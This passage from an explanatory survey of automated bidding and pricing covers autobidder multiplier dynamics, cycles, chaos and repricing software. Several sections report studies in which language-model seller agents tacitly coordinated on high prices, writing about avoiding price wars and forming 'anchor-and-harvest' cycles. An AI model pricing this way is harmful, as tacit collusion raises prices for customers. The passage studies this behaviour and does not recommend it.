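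The models' written reasoning offers some evidence about why. Models with the instructions that led to higher prices wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues paused the simulation, replaced a model's latest reasoning with text about avoiding a price war, and resumed the simulation. Prices were then substantially higher. The models also tended to respond to a rival's low price by setting low prices for the next several periods. This pattern is much closer to what economists call collusion than anything a Q-learner without memory does.

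Fish and colleagues found similar results in first-price auctions, where low bids correspond to high prices. Their evidence about price wars and retaliation comes from sellers, though, and bidders may reason differently. If bidders reason the same way, showing them the winning bid might not increase competition as it does among Q-learners, because the winning bid could also reveal that a rival has stopped cooperating.

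These results also don't show how language models would bid for several ad slots at once. Fish and colleagues present their auctions as a counterpart to those of Banchio and Skrzypacz, which sold a single item. In the earlier two-slot example, where both bidders value a click at $1, each would earn 75 cents per round if both always bid zero, compared with about 56 cents in the best-response cycle and 50 cents in the mixed equilibrium. A model trying to avoid a bidding war would have good reason to keep bidding zero, but one that considers only the next auction would bid a cent more, and bids would start rising again.

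## Autobidders with return-on-spend targets: equilibrium, cycles and chaos

On most large ad platforms, software now does the bidding. Overture's Auto Bidding tool needed a maximum bid for each keyword, but a modern autobidder takes instructions for a whole campaign. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example: get as many clicks as possible while spending at most $1,000 a day, at most $2 per click on average and never more than $10 for any one click. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) lists two other common instructions, a target cost per conversion (usually a sale) and a target return on ad spend.

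Researchers describe autobidding as the normal way to bid. In the December 2025 version of *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) call bidding agents "near-universally adopted across all mature advertising platforms". Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) write in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* that autobidding increasingly dominates online advertising. Several of these researchers work at Microsoft or Google, but neither group says what share of ad spending goes through autobidders.

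Autobidders of this kind buy as much value as they can within the advertiser's limits, whereas most bidders in the earlier auctions maximized profit. Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024) see no consensus on why this became standard, but they suggest some reasons in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*. An advertiser can easily check its total spending and total sales, whereas checking that software maximized profit would require detailed knowledge of every auction. Firms also compare advertising channels and judge their marketing departments by average return.

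### One multiplier for all bids

An autobidder first predicts what each click is worth. If the advertiser accepts an average cost of $20 per sale and one click in twenty leads to a sale, a click is worth $1. This value already includes the target, so the advertiser meets the target as long as its clicks cost no more in total than they are worth. Some clicks can cost more than $1 if others cost less.

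The software then multiplies each value by the same number, the multiplier m, and bids the result. Suppose each round of second-price auctions sells four clicks, each worth $1 to the advertiser, and the highest rival bids for them are 50 cents, 90 cents, $1.50 and $2.00.

| Multiplier | Clicks won | Total cost | Total value | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 1.5 | 2 | $1.40 | $2.00 | +60¢ |
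| Between 1.5 and 2 | 3 | $2.90 | $3.00 | +10¢ |
| Above 2 | 4 | $4.90 | $4.00 | −90¢ |

A profit-maximizing bidder would keep m at 1, because the third click costs $1.50 and is worth only $1. The autobidder buys it because the first two clicks left enough slack in its return-on-spend target to allow it.

The software raises m when there is slack and lowers it when the advertiser is missing its target. Paes Leme and colleagues write this rule as

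dmᵢ/dt = Uᵢ(m),

where mᵢ is bidder i's multiplier, m on the right is the list of everyone's multipliers, and Uᵢ is bidder i's slack, its total value minus its total payment. In the example, m climbs from 1 at a rate of 0.6, then from 1.5 at a rate of 0.1. Above 2 it falls at a rate of 0.9, so it hovers at 2, and the advertiser wins the fourth click about a tenth of the time. It then pays exactly $20 per sale on average.

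The total change in m equals the total slack, so if m stays between 0 and some bound B for a time T, the average slack is within B/T of zero. The rule therefore meets the target over time, whether or not m settles.

In second-price auctions, scaling all bids by the same multiplier is the best strategy when no single ad matters much. Paes Leme and colleagues leave out the difficulties of prediction by assuming that each autobidder knows all the values and prices it faces, and that the same auctions repeat, so that only the multipliers change.

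### Two bidders settle, but not always well

Suppose two bidders, A and B, compete for two items in separate second-price auctions. A values item 1 at 2 and item 2 at 1, while B values item 1 at 1 and item 2 at 2. As long as each wins the item it values more, A pays B's bid on item 1, which equals B's multiplier m_B, so A's slack (value minus payment) is 2 − m_B. Likewise, B's slack is 2 − m_A. Both multipliers can stay at 2, where each bidder pays exactly what its item is worth to it.

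This equilibrium is unstable. If m_A is 2.1 and m_B is 2, B pays 2.1 for an item worth 2, so its multiplier falls. That lowers the price of A's item, A's multiplier rises, and the gap keeps growing. The process ends with m_A at 2, m_B at 1 and A winning both items. If B had started with the slightly higher multiplier, B would have won both. A pays 1 for the first item and 2 for the second, which equals their combined value to A of 3. The total value would have been 4 if each bidder had won its favorite.

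Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two bidders always converge to some equilibrium, for any number of items. The proof assumes that each item is small enough for slack to change smoothly, and that the multipliers stay bounded. Raising a multiplier that is already above 1 always reduces that bidder's own slack, since the extra items cost more than they are worth. As a result, the area of any region of starting points shrinks as the dynamics run. A loop would enclose a region that the dynamics carry onto itself, with the same area, so no loop can exist. The argument doesn't extend to three bidders, because the dynamics then shrink volume, and a loop encloses no volume.

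### The three-bidder loop

Paes Leme and colleagues found a loop in a market with three bidders and three items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's value | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B's value | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C's value | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each bidder normally wins the item it values at 2 and pays the bid of the one other bidder interested in it. A therefore sets B's price, B sets C's, and C sets A's.

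1. A's multiplier rises, so B's item costs more.
2. B misses its target and its multiplier falls, which makes C's item cheaper.
3. C has slack and its multiplier rises, so A's item costs more.
4. A misses its target and its multiplier falls. The same effects now go round the ring with the opposite sign, until A's multiplier rises again.

A's increase returns to it as a higher price, but only after a delay. The slacks are 2 − m_C for A, 2 − m_A for B and 2 − m_B for C, so all three multipliers could stay at 2. Solving these equations shows that small deviations from 2 spiral outwards, growing nearly fortyfold with each turn. The growth stops when the multipliers are so far apart that one bidder starts to win another's item.

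Paes Leme and colleagues used random values instead of fixed ones in their simulations, because ties otherwise complicate the path. On average, each bidder's favorite item is still worth twice as much as its other item. Three randomly chosen starting points all led to the same loop, which is numerical evidence that this particular loop is a stable limit cycle.

### Larger markets

When bidders form a ring in which each raises the price for the next, their behavior depends on whether the number of bidders is even or odd. A high multiplier pushes down the next bidder's multiplier, and a low one lets the next rise. In an even ring, high and low multipliers can alternate all the way round, and either set of alternate bidders can be the high one. This pattern can't occur in an odd ring, because at least two neighbors would both be high or both be low.

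| Market | What the simulated multipliers do |
|---|---|
| Ring of four | Settle with high and low multipliers alternating, in one of two arrangements |
| Ring of five | Repeat a stable loop |
| Nine bidders in three linked rings of three | Move quasi-periodically |

Quasi-periodic motion combines rhythms whose periods have an irrational ratio. It never repeats exactly, but it is regular enough to predict.

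Paes Leme and colleagues also prove that, for any linear system of differential equations, they can build an autobidding market whose multipliers follow any given solution over a finite period. Some linear systems have quasi-periodic solutions, so quasi-periodic behavior is proven to be possible in these markets as well as seen in simulations. The construction requires values chosen to match the equations, plus two extra bidders whose multipliers stay constant.

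The other result is that a market can be built to encode a set of logical conditions. Certain multipliers end up either high or low, standing for true and false, and each stable equilibrium corresponds to a way of satisfying the conditions. The conditions "X is not Y, Y is not Z, and Z is not X" form the odd ring again and cannot all be satisfied, so the corresponding market has no stable equilibrium. In large markets of this kind, finding out whether a stable equilibrium exists can be very hard.

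Computing an equilibrium is hard even if it need not be stable. Huang, Liu and Yan (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* that the problem is FIXP-complete for return-on-spend bidders in second-price auctions. FIXP is a class of problems that involve finding a point that a function leaves unchanged, such as computing an exact Nash equilibrium for three players. The result holds even if at most two bidders want each item and no bidder wants more than four items. Getting within a given distance of an equilibrium is correspondingly hard, and the same results hold for generalized second-price (GSP) auctions with budgets or return targets.

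Hardness results describe the worst markets, so they don't show that typical markets fail to settle. They do make it very unlikely that any efficient bidding software could reach equilibrium in every market. Equilibrium is much easier to compute when budget-limited bidders scale their bids in first-price auctions, because it is the solution of a convex optimization problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

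### First-price payment and mixtures

First-price payment makes these dynamics simple. A winner pays its own bid, which is mᵢ times the item's value, so if bidder i wins items worth Vᵢ in total, its slack is

Uᵢ = (1 − mᵢ)Vᵢ.

The autobidder's multiplier falls whenever it is above 1 and rises whenever it is below 1. Rivals affect Vᵢ, so they can change how fast the multiplier moves, but not its direction. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that all multipliers converge to 1 for any market structure, again assuming that slack changes smoothly.

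They also simulated a market with two linked rings of three bidders, in which the winner pays λ times the second-highest bid plus 1 − λ times its own. When λ was above about 0.85, the multipliers kept moving, though over a narrower range as λ fell. Below that level they settled, at values closer to 1 as λ approached zero.

The 0.85 threshold comes from one simulated market, but the single ring of three with fixed values has a similar one. In that ring, A's slack is 2 − λm_C − 2(1 − λ)m_A. The m_C term carries delayed feedback round the ring, and the m_A term immediately pulls A's own multiplier back. Small deviations die out when λ is below 0.8. In both cases, making a modest part of the payment first-price is enough to stop the oscillation.

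This differs from Overture's experience, where first-price payment caused the cycling, because the bidders behave differently. The formula for Uᵢ also holds when there are several slots, so if Overture's advertisers had used this rule, the 60-cent advertiser would have bid 60 cents and stayed there, even though 5 cents would have bought the same lower slot. At a bid of 5 cents, the unspent 55 cents would have counted as slack, and the bid would have risen.

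Paes Leme and colleagues point out that scaling all bids by one number can be suboptimal in first-price auctions, so their convergence result depends on a reasonable but possibly inferior strategy. An advertiser could do better by saving money in some auctions and buying more clicks in others. Smarter software that looked for the lowest winning bid in each auction would still have the incentive to keep changing its bids that drives saw-tooth cycles.

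### Chaos in a constructed market

Chaotic motion is harder to predict than quasi-periodic motion because small differences grow exponentially. Anagnostides and colleagues look for chaos in the same second-price model, first with multipliers that change continuously. They build a market that imitates Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit with three changing quantities that is a standard example of chaos.

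The circuit needs some quantities that push each other up, but in these auctions a bidder's multiplier mostly falls when a rival's rises. So they add a bidder whose multiplier stays close to 3 − m, where m is the multiplier of an existing bidder. When m rises, this multiplier falls, which helps any third bidder whose costs the new bidder raises. The circuit also has one component with a curved response. They reproduce it with many items that have reserve prices, choosing the number of items at each price so that a bidder's slack follows the required curve.

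Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the market's equations can match the circuit's as closely as one likes. They rely on computation for evidence that the market is chaotic, because systems with nearly identical equations can behave differently in the long run. They estimate that a small difference between two starting points grows exponentially at a rate of about 0.142 per unit of time, so a difference of one part in a million would reach full size after about 97 units.

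They also check a geometric condition that an earlier researcher used in a computer-assisted proof that the original circuit is chaotic. The market appears to satisfy it when the imitation is accurate enough, but this check lacks the earlier proof's rigorous error bounds. The case for chaos in continuous time therefore rests on strong numerical evidence and a proof that the market imitates the circuit, which is slightly weaker than the abstract's claim of formal chaos.

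The market is highly contrived, with items and reserve prices tuned to mimic Chua's circuit. But the circuit stays chaotic when its components are imprecise, so the market should also stay chaotic when its items and reserve prices are somewhat imprecise. The result rules out any general proof that continuous return-on-spend dynamics are predictable, but it doesn't show that ordinary ad markets are chaotic.

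### Chaos from large steps

Real software changes its bids in steps, which can produce cycles or chaos even in a very simple market. Anagnostides and colleagues use the two bidders and two items above, with values of 2 and 1. After each round, the software multiplies m by e^(ηU), where η is the learning rate and U is the slack. If both bidders start with the same m, they stay equal, and each step multiplies m by e^(η(2 − m)).

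- With η below 1, multipliers that start near 2 settle there.
- With η at ln 3, or about 1.1, m can alternate between 1 and 3.
- With η at ln 5, or about 1.61, and above, the dynamics are provably chaotic.

With the setting at ln 5, a bid multiplier that starts at 1 becomes 5, 0.04, 0.94, 5.18 and 0.03 over the next five rounds. A sensible advertiser would not use this setting, because it makes the software quintuple every bid after a single round in which it paid half of what its item was worth.

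The market in this example is natural, but the software is contrived. It lets the multiplier m fall below 1, although a value-maximizing bidder in a second-price auction has no reason to bid below value. If the software keeps m at 1 or above, the chaos disappears and m alternates between two levels. The chaos also disappears if the software adds ηU to m instead of multiplying. The example requires the bidders to start with exactly the same multiplier, and in the continuous version of this market any difference between their multipliers grows until one bidder wins everything.

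Additive updates to the multiplier can produce chaos even without competition. In another market, a single bidder faces a spread of reserve prices, and at high learning rates its multiplier follows the logistic map, a textbook example of chaos.

In the two-bidder market, the seller earns an average of 4 per round under chaos, the same as when the multipliers settle at 2. Each of the two items sells for m, and m must average 2 as long as it stays within bounds, because ln m changes by η(2 − m) each round. In the single-bidder market, chaos lowers both average revenue and average value well below their equilibrium levels.

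### Half of the best achievable value

If multipliers may never settle, the platform needs an assurance about the outcome that holds without equilibrium. Gaitonde and colleagues give one for bidders with budgets, and Lucier and colleagues extend it to bidders who also have return targets. Both measure liquid welfare, which is the most that advertisers would be willing to pay for the ads they received.

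Suppose an advertiser has a budget of $100 and wants at least $2 of sales per dollar spent. If its ads bring in $150 of sales, it would pay at most $75 for them, so they add $75 to liquid welfare. If they bring in $300, they add only $100, because the advertiser can't spend more than its budget.

The budget algorithm bids the value divided by 1 + μ. After each auction, it raises μ if the advertiser paid more than its budget per auction and lowers μ if it paid less. Lucier and colleagues' algorithm keeps two such numbers, one for the budget and one for the return target, updates both after every auction, and uses whichever gives the lower bid. Each number therefore reflects how much room the advertiser has left under that limit, and the algorithm starts cautiously enough never to break either limit.

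If all advertisers use the algorithm, expected liquid welfare is at least half of the best achievable, minus an error that matters less as the number of auctions grows. The proof relies on what each advertiser bid when it missed an ad that it would have received in the best allocation.

1. If it was bidding at least its target price, the winner paid at least that much, so the platform's revenue covers the lost value.
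2. If it was bidding less, its budget was the reason. Over such a stretch it spends its budget at about the planned rate, and the best allocation can't credit it with more than that.
3. The best achievable value is therefore at most the liquid welfare achieved plus the platform's revenue.
4. Advertisers never pay more than they are willing to, so revenue is at most the liquid welfare achieved. The best achievable value is at most twice that amount.

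The proof does not require the bids to converge. It covers first-price and second-price auctions, GSP auctions in which click rates depend on slots and ads separately, and any other auction where no group of bidders could do better by striking its own deal with the seller. A generalized first-price (GFP) auction also meets this condition because winners pay their full bids.

The other conditions are more restrictive. All advertisers must use the algorithm, and their values must come from the same probability distribution in every auction, though one advertiser's value can be correlated with another's. The learning rate must be small, roughly one over the square root of the number of auctions. This excludes the large-step software in the chaos examples, including the single bidder whose value fell. The continuous equation dmᵢ/dt = Uᵢ(m) is closely related to the algorithm, but the theorem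 doesn't cover it directly.

The error also matters in shorter campaigns. Lucier and colleagues simulated 16 advertisers over 9,000 auctions. In that setting, if the unknown constant in the error were 1, the error would exceed half of the best achievable value, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The simulations are therefore evidence separate from the theorem, and they covered twelve combinations of payment rules, budgets and value distributions. The multipliers didn't always settle, but the algorithm stayed within every limit and produced about as much liquid welfare as an established alternative.

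### What the total hides from one advertiser

The guarantee covers the total across all advertisers, so a single advertiser can still get nothing. In the market with two bidders, suppose each values its favorite item at 100 and the other at 1. There is again an equilibrium in which A wins both items. A gets 101 out of a possible 200, just over half. B gets nothing, but it hasn't missed its return target because it spent nothing. Examples like this show that one half is the best possible guarantee for these equilibria.

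In the three-bidder loop, each advertiser overpays for part of every cycle and recovers later. An advertiser that stops its campaign before it has made up for overpaying, or that needs its sales in a particular week, doesn't get the average result over time.

Lucier and colleagues give only a weak guarantee for individual advertisers. When there is a budget, the software can't match the usual benchmark, the best fixed bid in hindsight, against arbitrary rivals, because it can't know whether to spend now or save for later. So they compare the algorithm with the bids that would exactly meet the limits in every auction. Even when rivals' bids follow a fixed distribution, their bound on the average loss per auction shrinks by less than a factor of six over a million auctions. When the rivals are also learning, they say the bound isn't meaningful.

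Advertisers did better than this in the simulations, where their average regret against the best fixed multiplier fell steadily even when multipliers hadn't settled. This is in some tension with Yang, Kumar and Kroer's result that large fluctuations cause high regret, though the fluctuations in the simulations may have been too small or brief to have that effect.

Gaitonde and colleagues show that when bidders have budgets, every bidder can have low regret while liquid welfare is an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable. The guarantee of one half comes instead from the particular way the algorithms track spending.

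Much stronger guarantees are possible in some markets. *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions* (Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) studies first-price auctions in which advertisers have budgets and every win is worth the same. After each auction, an advertiser's bidding software adds η(ρ − p) to its bid, where η is the step size, ρ is the advertiser's budget per auction and p is what it just paid. An advertiser that uses this rule and has a tenth of the total budget is certain to win at least 97,000 of a million auctions, however its rivals bid within their budgets.

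If everyone uses the rule, the bids also settle into a narrow band. The updates amount to moving downhill on a single bowl-shaped function of all the bids, a structure most auction models lack. After a starting period, an advertiser with a tenth of the total budget wins about 100 of any 1,000 consecutive auctions, with an error that doesn't grow with the length of the campaign. Advertisers with equal budgets take turns winning.

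An advertiser whose wins differ in value has some protection against a strategic rival. In *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) study an advertiser in second-price auctions whose software raises or lowers its multiplier in proportion to its underspending or overspending. A rival with its own budget can gain by spending heavily in one phase of the campaign and lightly in another. They prove that, under a mild condition on values, the rival would gain very little more by constantly changing its bids to exploit the software's delayed reactions. This limits what the rival can take, but the advertiser's wins can still be spread unevenly over time.

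## Price cycles among automated sellers

Researchers rarely see automated advertisers' bids, but sellers' prices are public, and many online sellers set them with software that reacts to rivals. This software undercuts rivals much as Overture's bidding software outbid them, and its prices can also cycle, falling in small steps and then jumping back up.

### Undercutting as outbidding turned upside down

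Suppose a product costs nothing to supply, and each customer buys one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is at most $10. A seller that charges $7 makes $7 on a sale, and a bidder that pays $3 for an item it values at $10 also gains $7. Cutting the price to $6 corresponds to raising the bid to $4, and in both cases the loser gets nothing. This market is therefore a first-price auction for one item, with a price of p corresponding to a bid of 10 − p.

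The match is less exact if customers buy less as the price rises. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff's study of sellers on Amazon, simulates a market in which customers buy 20 − p units at a price of p dollars, units cost nothing to supply and prices are whole dollars. A monopolist would charge $10 and earn $100 per turn. Two sellers then take turns changing their prices, each following a simple rule.

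- The undercutter always charges $1 less than its rival.
- The cycler also charges $1 less, except that it resets to $16 when its rival reaches $5.

| Turn | Who moves | Cycler's price | Undercutter's price | Who sells | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cycler resets | $16 | $5 | Undercutter | $75 |
| 2 | Undercutter | $16 | $15 | Undercutter | $75 |
| 3 | Cycler | $14 | $15 | Cycler | $84 |
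| 4 | Undercutter | $14 | $13 | Undercutter | $91 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 12 | Undercutter | $6 | $5 | Undercutter | $75 |
| 13 | Cycler resets | $16 | $5 | Undercutter | $75 |

Over the twelve turns of a cycle, the cycler earns about $38 per turn and the undercutter about $50. No other floor and ceiling would earn the cycler more. If the cycler stopped resetting its price, the two would undercut each other until neither made any money. The average selling price is $9.58, close to the monopoly price.

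A seller that resets its price gives up immediate earnings, unlike a bidder that dropped its bid on Overture. When its rival is at $5, the cycler could charge $4 and earn $64 on that turn, but it forgoes this to bring prices back up. A bidder in a two-slot auction can fall back on the lower slot, so a saw-tooth appears even when bidders look only one move ahead. Sellers that look only one move ahead have no reason to reset. To cycle, sellers need either some foresight, as in the Edgeworth cycles of Maskin and Tirole, or a rule that triggers the reset.

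### Resetting rules on Amazon

Musolff's data come from a company that sets prices for independent sellers on Amazon, and cover hundreds of thousands of products from August 2018 to March 2020. Amazon lists all offers for a product together and features one of them, usually the cheapest, in a panel called the Buy Box. Musolff estimates that a seller loses more than half its Buy Box demand if a rival cuts its price by 1 percent.

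The software follows fixed rules. A merchant chooses how far to undercut, sets a minimum and a maximum price, and decides what happens when a rival goes below the minimum. Many tools can then raise the price to the maximum, as the cycler does. Others reset on a schedule. Informed has a "Smart Price Reset" that runs in the hours when the product has sold least, so that the merchant loses few sales. SellerSnap has a "Yo-Yo" rule, which in one example raises the price to its maximum for 20 minutes every three hours.

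Most of this software initially lowered prices. Musolff finds that sellers who began using it cut their prices by 16.93 percent, and that market prices fell by 9.67 percent. By contrast, when a seller with fewer than six serious competitors adopted a resetting rule, both its competitors' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4 percent. Rivals followed slowly, and the Buy Box price was about 3 percent higher after 30 days and 8 percent higher after 90. In more crowded markets the effect on rivals was weaker and less clear. Sellers chose when and where to reset, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but the size and timing of the increases are what one would expect if resets lead rivals to raise their prices.

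Cycles were still rare. Musolff's test counts only runs of at least four cycles, in each of which the price falls for at least seven steps in a row. By this test, 1.49 percent of the time exactly one seller of a product was cycling. When at least one was cycling, a second was too 35 percent of the time, so at least one seller was cycling about 2.3 percent of the time. The test is strict and misses many real cycles, but Musolff also describes cycling as relatively rare, even among products where at least one merchant used repricing software.

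One reason may be that a cycle requires two sellers with different pricing rules. In Musolff's model, two undercutters drive the price down to cost. So do two cyclers, because each gains by setting its price range slightly below the other's. Adding a second undercutter to a market with one cycler and one undercutter also ends the cycle, because the undercutters keep undercutting each other and neither follows the cycler back up. On Overture, by contrast, two advertisers with the same software could cycle.

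In the model, when one cycler competes with one undercutter, the average price over the cycle equals the monopoly price. The model also predicts that cycling and prices could rise considerably if the available tools stay the same.

Whether sellers cycle may depend on which rules their pricing tools offer. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had 966 people design pricing rules on a dashboard modeled on commercial ones. Pairs of rules then competed for 50 rounds at prices from 2 to 10, with no costs and one unit sold per round, so the market exactly mirrors a one-item auction. Some pairs of cycling rules are equilibria, but participants rarely built a cycling rule themselves. When the dashboard offered a ready-made cycling rule along with two other rules, about 30 percent of the chosen rules were cycling rules.

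The average price was about 3.4 when participants had only the basic dashboard, and about 4.3 when they had ready-made cycling rules and a warning about price wars. The warning alone raised prices nearly as much, so the cycling rules explain little of the increase. The average price was highest, about 5.3, when the dashboard recommended that both sellers start at 10 and use tit-for-tat, which follows the rival's price instead of undercutting it. A dashboard that recommends matching can therefore raise prices more than one that offers cycling, and the resulting stable prices are harder to detect.

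### Learning to reset

Software can also learn to reset prices without a built-in rule. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, simulated two Q-learners that took turns setting prices. Each learner based its price on the rival's current one, so it could respond to a cut, unlike Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders, which had no memory. Prices ran from 0 to 1, sellers had no costs, and customers bought 1 − p units from the cheaper seller, so the monopoly price was one half. Each run lasted up to 500,000 turns, and random exploration had almost stopped by the end.

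The outcome depended on how many prices the learners could choose from.

| | 7 possible prices | 25 possible prices |
|---|---|---|
| Runs ending in a Nash equilibrium | 667 of 1,000 | Almost none |
| Usual price path | Fixed price | Gradual fall, then a jump |
| Estimates each learner has to keep | 49 | 625 |
| Profit from matching a rival at one half | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Profit from undercutting it by one step | 0.222 | 0.248 |

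With seven prices, 241 runs settled at the monopoly price. When Klein forced one seller in these runs to cut its price, the other responded, prices spiraled down, and the seller that had cut lost more than it gained. Prices returned to the monopoly level within a few turns. This is evidence that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts.

A fixed price is probably harder to hold with 25 prices because there is more to learn and a small cut takes the whole market at almost the same price (see the last three rows of the table, which follow from the set-up). Instead, the price falls step by step until one learner resets it to a higher level, and it is the same learner throughout a run. Maskin and Tirole's sellers randomize over who resets, but Q-learners can't learn to randomize. The seller that never resets earns at least about half the monopoly profit and is playing a best response. The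 other earns less and could do better with a different strategy, so these cycles are generally not equilibria. Average profits still stay above the competitive benchmark.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Artificial Collusion*, a later analysis, finds that Q-learning learns collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective, and only if competitors are committed to the same algorithm. Hillenbrand and colleagues note that fixed rules are still far more common in online retail than learning software.

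The best-known field evidence of learning comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) recounts that margins rose 28 percent in local duopolies when both stations adopted pricing software, while prices didn't change at stations with no local rival. Klein notes that the increase was gradual, which would fit sellers learning to coordinate. But the researchers inferred from pricing changes which stations had adopted the software, and they couldn't inspect it. Higher margins alone also don't show that prices were cycling.

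### Price paths of language-model sellers

Language models can produce price cycles without a resetting rule or hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies sellers of identical products, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers and no price can exceed 0.36. Total demand is fixed, so this too is a one-item auction, except that the lowest bid wins.

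Ordinary learning algorithms mostly behaved as they do in that auction. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB priced near cost. Two UCB learners kept prices near the ceiling, just as UCB1 bidders kept their bids low in display-advertising simulations.

The language models' prices depended heavily on the information they had. In one market, an agent running Gemini 3 Flash received the full price history and set a price each round. Its rival, running the same model, received only a summary and assigned probabilities to a list of prices.

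- When both could see the other's prices, they moved to the top after about 45 rounds. The first agent then stayed at 0.36. The second matched it two thirds of the time, undercut it by one step in the remaining rounds, and earned 66 percent of the profit.
- When the second agent couldn't see its rival's prices, the market cycled. The first agent repeatedly returned to a high price and the second followed below it, until the first briefly dropped lower to win back sales. The average price was 0.26, and the second agent earned 71 percent of the profit.

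Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". The agent that holds the price up is usually not the one that profits most from it, much like the cycler in the worked example.

The market price also cycled with three agents that all saw the full history, repeatedly falling towards cost and jumping back up. The agents took 42, 34 and 23 percent of the profit. Four such agents also failed at first to keep prices high, but from round 74 they all stayed at the ceiling. Two agents running GPT-5.6 Terra with medium reasoning alternated between restoring a high price and undercutting it. Each result comes from a single run of 300 rounds, so these runs show that such cycles can occur, but not how often, or whether a fourth seller stabilizes the price.

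The agents' written notes suggest that some of them considered the future effects of their prices. Agents that saw the full history often wrote about avoiding price wars, and sometimes rejected a profitable cut because the rival might respond with lower prices. Such notes don't always reliably explain why a model acted, but these are consistent with the prices. In a separate market with differentiated products, hiding the rival's price roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level, in five runs per setting. This is some evidence that publishing the winning bid could make language-model bidders less competitive, the opposite of its effect on Q-learners.

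Language models that only design a pricing rule and then let it run seem less likely to cycle. Hillenbrand and colleagues gave several models the same dashboard as their human participants. Most models chose tit-for-tat with a high starting price, especially with reasoning switched on, and GLM-5 with reasoning reached higher prices than any group of people.

### Who gains and who pays

| Cycle | How the agents chose | Who gains | Who pays |
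|---|---|---|---|
| Overture's autobidders | Fixed rule with a maximum bid | The search engine, if bids climb to full value | Advertisers |
| Best-responding bidders, two slots | Looking one move ahead | Advertisers | The search engine |
| Amazon repricers | Fixed rules, including resets | Sellers, especially the undercutter | Customers |
| Klein's Q-learners | Learning | Sellers, especially the one that never resets | Customers |
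| Language-model sellers | Reasoning from past rounds | Sellers, often unequally | Customers |

In an ad auction, the platform collects the bids, so it loses when competition weakens, as customers do in a retail market. A retail platform that takes a commission on sales can gain from higher prices, as Hillenbrand and colleagues note, so it has less reason to stop a cycle. The companies that supply the repricing tools also want their clients to be profitable.

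Customer demand limits how far a seller raises its price in a cycle, and bidding has no equivalent limit. A bidder gains from every cent it takes off its bid as long as it keeps its slot, so after a collapse it drops to the minimum. A seller gains from a higher price only up to the monopoly level. The cycling seller in the example resets above that level, to $16, only because this delays the next reset. It would not go to $20, because nobody would buy at that price.

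An outbid advertiser gets the lower slot's share of clicks, which the auction's ranking rule fixes, while an undercut seller keeps only the customers who would stay with it at a higher price. Musolff considers less price-sensitive customers in an example where a seller undercut by 17 cents loses only about 5 percent of its sales. If the price steps are smaller than 17 cents, the cycling seller would rather hold its price near the monopoly level and let its rival price just below it. A bidding cycle ends for the same reason when two ad slots bring nearly the same number of clicks, but the bids settle at the minimum.

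## Auction rules and agent settings that stop the cycling

When Google launched AdWords Select in February 2002, its auction differed from Overture's in two ways. It ranked ads by the bid multiplied by the estimated click rate, instead of by the bid alone, and it charged each advertiser only the smallest bid that would have kept its place. The pricing rule removed the reason for the saw-tooth, and Overture adopted it as an option in June. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz show that the ranking rule can also give bids a resting point, even when advertisers pay exactly what they bid.

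### What second-price payment leaves open

In the generalized second-price auction (GSP), an advertiser pays just enough to beat the next bid, so it saves nothing by lowering its own. This removes the motive for the collapse, but it doesn't determine what advertisers should bid. On the earlier page, the top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the lower one gets 100, and the advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. Suppose the $2 advertiser bids $2. The $4 advertiser then earns 100 × ($4 − $2) = $200 an hour in the lower slot, and its bid affects only what the leader pays. It can safely bid up to $3, because if the leader then bid just below it, the $4 advertiser would get the top slot and earn 200 × ($4 − $3), which is also $200. The leader prefers the top slot at any price below $6 a click. At $6, it would earn $800 an hour in either slot.

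So bids can settle with the $4 advertiser bidding $3, which earns the seller $800 an hour, or bidding $4, which earns it $1,000. Edelman and colleagues call these outcomes locally envy-free, meaning that no advertiser would gain by swapping places and payments with the one above. The locally envy-free outcome that earns the seller least matches the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments. To argue that advertisers end up there, they analyze a hypothetical auction in which a clock price rises and advertisers drop out one at a time. But real advertisers can raise and lower their bids in any order, and the $4 advertiser can raise its rival's costs without paying more itself, which is how bid jamming starts.

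In a rough test using Overture's records, Yuan's *Comparing Different Yahoo Sponsored Search Auctions* compares bids just before and just after June 26, 2002, when the second-price option began. About 70 percent of bidders took it up immediately. Yuan estimates that the option made them change their bids 36 percent more often and widened each one's daily range of bids by $1.31. But ad placement improved a little, with the higher-value advertiser of a pair ranking first about 4 percentage points more often.

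These estimates are weak evidence that second-price payment made the market less stable. The records begin only eleven days before the change. The estimated increase is 6.8 bid changes a day with a standard error of 10.6, so only the percentage version is clearly above zero. Yuan also treats each bidder as if everyone in its auction paid under the same rule, although bidders under both rules competed for the same slots. And a bid under the new option was a maximum, which an advertiser could change a lot without changing what it paid. Still, the records show no sign that the option made bidding more stable. Yuan guesses that Google did better because quality scores made it harder to win a place just by adjusting a bid. Yahoo started ranking by quality in 2007.

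### First-price payment returns, but not to search

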